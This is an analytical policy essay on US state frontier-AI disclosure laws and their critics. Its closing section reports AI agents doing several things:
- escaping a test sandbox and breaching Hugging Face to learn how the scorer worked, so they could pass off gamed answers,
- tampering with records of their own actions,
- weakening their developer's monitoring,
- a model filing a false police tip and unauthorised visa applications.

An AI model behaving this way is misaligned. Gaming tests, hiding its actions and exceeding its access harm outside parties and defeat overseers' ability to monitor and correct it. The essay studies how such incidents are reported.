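State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and by March 2026 legislators in 45 states had introduced over 1,500 more, according to *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026). Ramaswamy and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. President Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" in place of a state patchwork (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Day (2025) made the same complaint about SB 53 on behalf of the American Innovators Network, a trade group for small firms, warning of 50 separate compliance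 regimes in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*.

Thierer's objections go beyond cost. He argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models. He also thinks the usual defence of state lawmaking, that states can experiment and learn from each other, fails when a company has to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, because California or New York then decides for the whole country.

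The bill counts overstate the problem for frontier developers, because they include anything that touches AI. The frontier laws have also grown more alike. When Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and later amendments aligned it with California's law, SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) found that the two laws now cover the same companies, except that New York exempts universities' academic research and requires some connection to the state. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from setting their own rules for frontier models, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

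But the next state may not copy them. A Michigan bill covers any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of computing power, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, expects that five or ten more definitions like that would make compliance much harder. It suggests that states share one definition of the frontier, and thinks SB 53 could be the model "even with all its flaws".

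A company can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has happened, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. This costs little, but Thierer objects to it because the stricter states then set the deadline for everyone. Similar state laws reduce the cost of complying with a patchwork, but they don't settle who should make the rules.

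Congress could resolve the patchwork of state laws by passing a national one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act, which combined transparency and incident-reporting duties with a three-year limit on state regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The patchwork objection is therefore mainly an argument for a national reporting law. It counts against the state laws if a national law was a realistic alternative, but much less if the alternative was no rule at all.

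### Premature rules and the first step to licensing

Rinehart mainly objected that the RAISE bill treated the model as the place to ensure safety. He wrote that leading companies were putting more effort into the systems around a model, such as content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring. A law that focuses on the wrong thing could require companies to keep reporting on it long after their engineers have turned to other safety measures.

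This objection is stronger against safety standards than against incident reports. A duty to describe how a model escaped its controls still makes sense if the controls were outside the model. The objection is also stronger against the computing threshold. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, published by a16z, the firm's investor Guido Appenzeller says any number written into law is "a time bomb" because AI chips became about 1,000 times faster in ten years. A threshold that now covers only a few giant laboratories could eventually cover a hobbyist.

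California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Legislators could use the advice to keep small companies outside the definitions or to bring more companies in. An article for lawyers in the National Law Review tells businesses to expect the definitions to expand.

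That possibility raises a broader fear that reporting is a first step to licensing. The most detailed example comes from China. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes how the Chinese government began in 2022 by making internet platforms register their algorithms. In 2023 it required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before release. According to Loesel, officials then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into a licence.

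Loesel was criticising a White House plan to review models before release, and the Chinese example fits that plan better than it fits SB 53. By 2023 a Chinese company had to complete a government procedure before launching, so officials could hold up a launch. An American developer files an incident report after the event and can continue operating without waiting for an official to accept it. A legislature would have to pass another law to turn this reporting duty into a licensing requirement.

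Events in the United States in 2026 still give the fear some support. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had made a breakthrough in cybersecurity. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the federal steps that followed amount to a de facto licensing regime. An executive order of 2 June expressly stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, yet ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos. No reporting mandate led to these restrictions, but they followed within weeks of a company publishing what its model could do.

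The states have also moved quickly. California required disclosure in 2025, Illinois added audits in 2026, and OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring. Some supporters have openly said that SB 53 should not be the last law. The earlier worked example shows how much this can matter. If the risk is low, the reporting mandate is worth 1 and the stronger rule −10. Suppose the mandate brings about the stronger rule with probability *r*. Its value in the low-risk state is then

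(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−10) = 1 − 11*r*,

which is negative once *r* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A sceptic who thinks AI is fairly safe needs only a modest fear of escalation to reject a mandate that looks harmless on its own.

The calculation uses the same *r* whatever the reports contain. But if AI is fairly safe, several years of uneventful reports should make a stronger rule harder to pass. The first-step objection is therefore strongest for someone who expects legislators to escalate regardless of the evidence, perhaps because an agency wants a larger role or because one frightening incident outweighs many minor ones.

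### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have some of this protection. The leading case on disclosure by technology companies is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in September 2024.

A California law required large social media companies to post their terms of service and to report to the state's Attorney General twice a year on how they moderated content. The companies had to state in these reports whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and X appealed.

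Courts are fairly lenient when the government makes a business disclose commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", provided the duty isn't unduly burdensome. A warning label can usually pass that test. The Ninth Circuit decided that the reports on content categories were not commercial speech because they did more than state the terms of a transaction. A company that defines hate speech has to "express a view" on a contested political subject. The court therefore applied a much stricter test, which the reports failed because they went further than the state needed to help consumers make informed choices. It told the trial judge to block that part of the law and consider whether the rest could stand alone.

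Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that many proposed AI mandates would fail for the same reason, because a developer forced to speculate about future dangers is also expressing a view. He also cites a second Ninth Circuit case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the court rejected a duty to assess the risk that children would meet harmful material online. The court said that the First Amendment applies even when only the government will read the disclosure. Confidentiality alone would therefore not exempt the state laws' requirements to report incidents and summarize the risks of internal use.

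Perault has an interest in the outcome, and the cases are not about AI, but the argument does apply differently to incident reports and safety frameworks. An incident report gives a date and a plain account of what happened, which is about as factual as a compelled statement can be. The duty to report deception is the part most open to challenge, because the developer must decide that an event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A safety framework is more open to challenge than an incident report, since it describes how a company thinks about dangers that experts dispute. The states can answer that a framework describes the company's own product and procedures, that the company chooses its own thresholds, and that preventing mass casualties is a more urgent aim than informing social media users. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh these points, but the duty to report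 incidents could well survive even if the court struck down the frameworks.

### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Thierer borrows the line "paperwork favors the powerful" from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, who has worked on reforming government technology. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because somebody has to read the statute, write the procedures and train the staff whether the company has ten customers or ten million. A large company spreads that cost over far more revenue than a small one.

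The table applies the $700,000 from the stress test to three companies, assuming that each has to carry out the full set of duties.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.5% |
| $500 million | 0.14% |
| $20 billion | 0.0035% |

The smallest company bears 1,000 times the burden of the largest, relative to revenue. The time required may matter more to a small company than the money. Appenzeller describes AI start-ups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. Seven people work roughly 14,000 hours a year, so the first-year compliance work Rinehart estimates would take 8% to 20% of the company's time. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article, concludes that what the giants can treat as a cost of doing business is "an insurmountable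 barrier to entry" for start-ups.

Sceptics often support this with evidence from the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, for instance, cites studies that link the law to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied their technology for advertising, analytics and similar tasks. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors,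 which regulators had watched most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the law took effect, and the arrival of new apps fell by half. They modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide to enter the market, and estimated that the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any benefit to privacy.

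Both studies show that a well-meant rule can help the largest firms. But the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with a hobby app, and it restricts how they use the data as well as requiring disclosure. The AI mandates apply to a narrower group and require only disclosure.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), by Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, offers a closer comparison. Many American disclosure and governance rules apply only to listed companies whose publicly traded shares are worth more than a set amount, such as $75 million. Ewens and his co-authors found more companies just below these thresholds than they would expect if the rules cost nothing, and they used the excess to estimate what companies would pay to avoid the rules. For the median listed company, the total was about 4% of its market value. These costs explained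 only a small part of the long fall in the number of listed American companies.

Disclosure can be expensive, and a threshold spares smaller companies that expense but leads some of them to avoid growing past it. The AI laws should cause little of this. If the full duties cost $700,000 a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, staying below $500 million in annual revenue makes sense only if it would otherwise have earned less than $503.5 million, and few AI companies plan to stop growing in that range.

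### Whether the thresholds protect small firms

The main reply to the start-up argument is that the laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $20 million doesn't have to write a safety framework, so the current laws don't impose the 3.5% cost in the table. The information that smaller frontier developers must publish is also close to what Perault himself proposes. Like the laws, his "AI Model Facts" would cover a model's release date and languages. It would add a link to the model's terms of service, the company's location, the date the training data ends and scores on standard tests.

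The protection has gaps, though. The computing threshold counts the original training along with later fine-tuning, so a start-up that adapts a freely available model could become a frontier developer because of training that another company paid for. It would then owe the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer. Appenzeller points out that the start-up may not know how much computing went into the original model.

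Revenue can also be a poor measure of size. Appenzeller and Perault mention a company with few employees that reached annualized revenue of $500 million in about 15 months. It would have the same duties as Google. But a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer, and a16z itself prefers a revenue threshold to one based on computing power or training cost.

Legislators might later lower the revenue threshold, though California has so far raised its own. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), amendments to SB 53 in July 2025 set it at $100 million to exempt start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. The lowest tier of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act has no revenue floor, so the duties to publish and report would apply as soon as a company's training passed the computing threshold, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.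 The omission is deliberate. Under a threshold based only on revenue, as in the earlier federal draft, a laboratory with billions in funding and nothing to sell could train a frontier model without having to publish or report anything. But removing the floor would also cover a well-funded start-up that poses little danger, and it is difficult to draft a rule that includes one and exempts the other.

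The rules can also burden small firms less visibly, through contracts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* suggests that start-ups may adopt transparency reports and risk assessments because buyers, investors and acquirers come to expect them. In the study of web vendors, websites could be liable under the GDPR for what their suppliers did with visitors' data, and they responded by dropping small suppliers first. A large AI developer with 72 hours to report an incident has a similar reason to demand rapid notice from its contractors, and may prefer contractors with a compliance department. The effect should be weaker than under the GDPR, because the AI laws make the developer responsible for its own reports and don't make its customers liable for them.

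The argument that these laws favor large incumbents is therefore weak for the present version, though plausible for some future one. A compliance cost of a few hundred thousand dollars a year is unlikely to affect which companies survive when they all have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### OpenAI's motives

Critics suspected large developers of wanting regulation to keep others out even before the mandates existed. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for licensing in 2023, *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, replied that this was easy for an established company with billions in backing and called a licence a "regulatory moat".

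The charge was raised again in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that OpenAI could absorb costs that its competitors might not. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI had published a blueprint two months earlier that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state laws. Such national rules would free OpenAI from stricter state laws as well as conflicting ones.

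OpenAI probably does have commercial reasons for requesting the amendment, but it had also just suffered an embarrassing security breach and wanted to reassure regulators and investors. The amendment's effect depends much more on its wording than on OpenAI's motives. If only large developers had to monitor their models during training, the duty would fall on Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can pay for it. If every frontier developer had to, a new laboratory could face an engineering bill far above the cost of filing reports, which would give large firms a real advantage.

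Industry opponents have interests as well. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observes that they attacked SB 1047 in 2024 chiefly for its liability provisions. SB 53 left those provisions out, and they complained instead about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Those objections could still be right, but when companies oppose every version of a rule, their opposition is little help in judging which version is too expensive.

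### What would settle the question of cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new rules affect companies' practices or actual risks. Better evidence on cost should be fairly easy to collect. Ramaswamy and Perault propose that laws give companies a voluntary way to report their compliance costs, that the Commerce Department run an anonymous portal for the same purpose, and that a government office compare projected and actual costs every six to twelve months. They want the figures partly to help judges. When a company claims that a state law burdens interstate commerce, as xAI did when it sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, a court may have to decide whether the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, usually with almost no data.

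Voluntary cost figures would be biased, since companies that dislike a law have the most reason to report high costs. Independently audited time records would be more convincing, and they should separate the hours spent on legal duties from work the company would have done anyway. A statistical study like the one on listed companies won't work for years, because too few developers are near the $500 million threshold for a cluster below it to show up.

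New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, which allows a simple test of the patchwork objection. A developer that has already complied in California can record the extra hours that the other two states require. A few dozen would mean that complying with all three laws takes little more work than complying with one, while several hundred would support Thierer's objection. Measuring the effect on small firms requires records of how many start-ups have received contract terms that copy the mandates, how many customers they lost for refusing, and how many new developers pass the computing threshold each year.

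## The case that disclosure displaces stronger rules

Other critics think the mandates require too little, and would accept much higher compliance costs. They fear displacement, meaning that a disclosure law makes it harder to pass binding limits on what companies can build and release. Legislators have limited time and goodwill for AI, and after passing one law they may feel they have dealt with it. Companies gain legitimacy by pointing to a law they obey. Anyone who wants to postpone a stricter rule can ask to review the reports first. The opposing view is that disclosure makes stricter rules more likely.

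### The veto and the demand for evidence

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the local news site Mission Local, the bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. Transformer reports that the bill would have made large companies liable for catastrophic harm their models caused.

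OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom to oppose it, calling the dangers hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

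In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote Newsom's line as one of several recent calls to regulate AI only on strong evidence. They object that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to reveal. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. They also point out that industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

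One target of Casper and colleagues is a 2024 article whose first author, Rishi Bommasani, was later first author of the California report behind SB 53. Bommasani and his coauthors argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues object that the article's milestones for researchers and policymakers were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met, and that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties not disclosed in the article.

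But they propose more disclosure as the remedy. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require the label now. Incident reporting is one of the fifteen process measures they recommend. Another is independent risk assessment, which SB 53 doesn't require.

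The paper therefore supports only part of the displacement argument. It explains how a request for evidence can become a delaying tactic, but it doesn't claim that disclosure laws prevent binding ones. A critic who claims that they do has to show that "wait for the reports" is a more effective excuse than "wait for the evidence" was before reports existed. The new excuse could easily be less effective, because a company that must file reports has less control over what officials know.

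### What SB 53 left out

Newsom responded to critics of his veto by convening the working group that produced the California report. Transformer found no serious discussion of legal liability in the report. In July 2025 Wiener used its recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency bill, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The expanded bill did not require a kill switch or impose liability for catastrophes, though it would have required outside audits from 2030.

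Legislators then weakened SB 53 as well, removing the audit requirement in September. The table compares other provisions in earlier versions with the final law, using bill analyses from the California Assembly and the California Legislature.

| Provision | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |
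| Critical safety incidents | Some categories included events without harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Misleading statements about risk | Prohibited | Allowed if reasonable and in good faith |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |

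The change to whistleblower protection matters because frontier companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers only employees, and only when they disclose a violation of the law. That law doesn't protect a contractor who finds a grave danger that breaks no law.

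It is hard to find out who asked for these cuts. Just after the bill passed, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office said it couldn't name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, but it released no records of direct communication with Wiener.

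SB 53 can't have displaced the stronger SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. The working group is a more plausible cause of the veto, since it gave him another way to act on AI, but he might have vetoed the bill anyway. The cuts to SB 53 are also ambiguous evidence of displacement, because Newsom might have vetoed a stronger version.

### Wiener's second thoughts

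In February 2026 Wiener still thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By September a state official had said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that people who had dismissed warnings about such incidents as science fiction were wrong, and that he believed SB 1047 would have covered this one. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

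These complaints are about the veto of SB 1047. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, didn't say it had blocked anything better. He was also running for Congress at the time. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they didn't regret doing so, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

The reply from Newsom's office is better evidence for the displacement argument. His spokesperson told Mission Local that its inquiry "ignores" the fact that he had signed SB 53. Critics expect politicians to use disclosure laws this way, to answer anyone who asks why they haven't done more. But she also said that SB 53 was "designed to be updated", and Newsom began trying to update it that month.

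On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend outside evaluations, a kill switch and a longer list of reportable incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that some of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed. The resulting report in November went further, recommending that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). One of its four expert advisers, Alondra Nelson, had co-written the article that asked for strong evidence before committal policies. Her involvement is consistent with the hope that people who ask for evidence will act on it once they have it.

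None of these recommendations is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them. One related law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January, but Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes its independent verification system as voluntary.

The 2026 incidents probably explain most of this change. Kuang attributes Newsom's reversal to public alarm, and the governor's announcement cites dozens of cases in which models escaped their test environments. SB 53 gave Newsom a law to amend, although it didn't bring the Hugging Face breach to light. In his order, he asked how to verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires and how to extend its list of incidents. A state with no such law would have had to create the frameworks first.

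### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York shows how such a blueprint can weaken another state's law. The RAISE bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing unreasonably risky models. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with the exact wording of California's weaker law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in, but the final law does not ban risky releases.

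This is the best available example of displacement. Without SB 53, Hochul would have had no tested alternative to offer. But she could still have written an alternative herself or vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. A veto might have left New York with no law.

Illinois kept California's definitions but added annual independent audits, which California's legislators had cut from SB 53. The Illinois legislature approved the audits before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't explain that decision. Illinois is therefore better evidence for the stepping-stone argument than anything California did after the summer.

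The legislators who wrote the three state laws haven't lost interest in AI either. In September 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly asked leading companies to agree on an independently verified pace of development until safety research catches up, according to Capitol Releases. Wiener, who has since won his seat in Congress, also wants a strong federal regulator, mandatory audits and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

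### Three federal proposals and a ban

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill centered on risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software. By December 2026, a revised version was one of three major proposals before Congress. According to Transformer's comparison that month, *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

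They differ in how much control they would give the government:

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

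The MONITOR Act would go further than SB 1047, which left developers to assess their own models. The SAFE AI Act would bring back a form of the liability that SB 53 omitted, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further still. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, describes it in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill hasn't become law, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

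The displacement argument is strongest for people who want a pause or a ban. They could object even to the MONITOR Act, because a regulator that approves models accepts that companies will keep building them. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Wiener has not asked for a full pause, partly because anyone can already download and modify many open models.

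These proposals show that three state disclosure laws haven't satisfied the demand for regulation. They are weaker evidence that the laws increased that demand, since they came after a summer of alarming incidents. Introducing a strict bill is also much easier than passing one. Congress could still keep the reporting duties and drop the power to block models, as California and New York dropped their own strongest provisions.

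### How much displacement would matter

Both arguments depend on the baseline. As before, *p* is the probability of a stronger rule without a disclosure law, and *r* the probability with one. Displacement means that *r* is lower than *p*, and a stepping stone means that it is higher. Suppose that a mandate lowers the probability from 30% to 20%. With the invented payoffs of the earlier worked example, the results are:

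| State of the world | Without a mandate (*p* = 30%) | With a mandate (*r* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is low | −3 | −1.2 |
| Risk is high and gives warning | −76 | −36 |
| Risk is high and gives no warning | −79 | −86 |

Even though the mandate removes a third of the chance of a stronger rule, it does better than no mandate in two of the three states. If small accidents come before large ones, the reports prevent more harm than the lost chance of a stronger rule would have. If AI is fairly safe, displacement is a benefit. But if disaster comes without warning, the reports prevent nothing and the mandate changes the expected payoff by 70(*r* − *p*), so any displacement does harm. People who expect no warning therefore have the most reason to worry about displacement.

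The baseline also changes over time. In 2025 Newsom had recently vetoed the stronger bill, so *p* in California was probably close to zero and SB 53 had little to displace. As of late 2026, the governor, the governor-elect and several legislators all say they want binding rules, so a new law that only required disclosure could displace much more than SB 53 did.

### What would show displacement

Comparing states with and without disclosure laws would be misleading, because legislatures that are keen to regulate AI are more likely to pass both disclosure laws and stricter rules. Records of negotiations would be more useful. They could show that a legislator withdrew support for a stricter bill because a reporting law already existed, or that a company offered to accept disclosure if binding standards were dropped. The Public Press's failed search shows how hard such records can be to obtain.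 Displacement would be much easier to identify in a federal law that required disclosure and overrode stricter state rules, because the override would be in the law's text. The draft Great American AI Act, with its three-year limit on state regulation, came close to this in June.

California will provide an early test. Its new legislature meets on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". If lawmakers expand incident reporting and drop the other three on the grounds that reports are enough, that will be a clear example of displacement. If they pass binding standards and cite what companies filed under SB 53, that will be a clear example of disclosure leading to stronger rules. If they pass the standards but cite only the break-in at Hugging Face, the standards will be mostly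 a response to that incident.

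## Do the laws capture the incidents that matter?

California lawmakers are considering stricter rules largely because of incidents that the state's reporting law did not clearly cover. The best documented incident is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

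*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation. The activity that led to the breach began in May. The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, the company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

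In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it added that its models had also used accounts on four other services. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' activity was more widespread than previously believed, and that OpenAI had still released details only about the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study part of the record. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. They also corrected the early account of the motive. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate.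 The agents also put a good deal of effort into tampering with the records of their own actions.

Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. It is therefore still unclear what OpenAI knew about the warning signs in May and how it responded. OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how easily the behaviour could recur.

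### The four categories, one by one

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against the four categories of critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three are easy to rule out. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A catastrophic risk counts only if it comes about and does harm. The agents did carry out the kind of unsupervised cyberattack the definition describes, but the damage was far below fifty casualties or $1 billion. "Loss of control" describes the breach well in ordinary English, but that category also requires death or injury.

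That leaves deception, which has three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena were unsure in July whether this condition was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August findings about altered records make it much easier to show that it was. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and not the company, but a test's scorer and logs are part of how a company monitors its models.

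The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it was testing whether the models would deceive OpenAI or attack an outside company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's exception is narrower than that.

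Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach caused little financial harm and was far from causing mass casualties. But the legal definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both, so a regulator could reasonably have decided either way.

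California decided that the breach did not qualify. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the office that receives the reports, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 16 days later, so the best evidence of deception was not yet public. Arnold and Llerena object to this part of the law more generally, because officials often can't tell whether an event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe until they have the details, which incident reports are meant to provide.

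A duty to report would have changed little in this case. California's 15-day reporting period would have run from about 20 July to 4 August, ending two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The state's form requires only a short statement of what happened, and the public learned far more than that from the voluntary reports.

OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The AI Act may not have required this notification. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the prototype that led the attack.

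### Other incidents of 2026

The "German wiki" in that title is a disused coding site that OpenAI's agents took over in May and used to pass messages to each other. The table compares that takeover and the Hugging Face breach with four other disclosures. The details of the Medicare breach come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the details of the weakened monitoring come from ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Hoefer describes the two Anthropic cases.

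| Event | Developer detected it | Affected party learned of it | Route to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | 19–20 July | Detected it itself | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, from May | Weeks before September | Unclear | Outside researchers and Reuters; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal, June | By September | September | Public by November |
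| OpenAI agents weaken the company's own monitoring, two cases | By 20 October | OpenAI was the affected party | OpenAI on 20 October |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip, July | Late September | Early October | Anthropic in October |
| Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications, May and August | By October | October | Anthropic in October |

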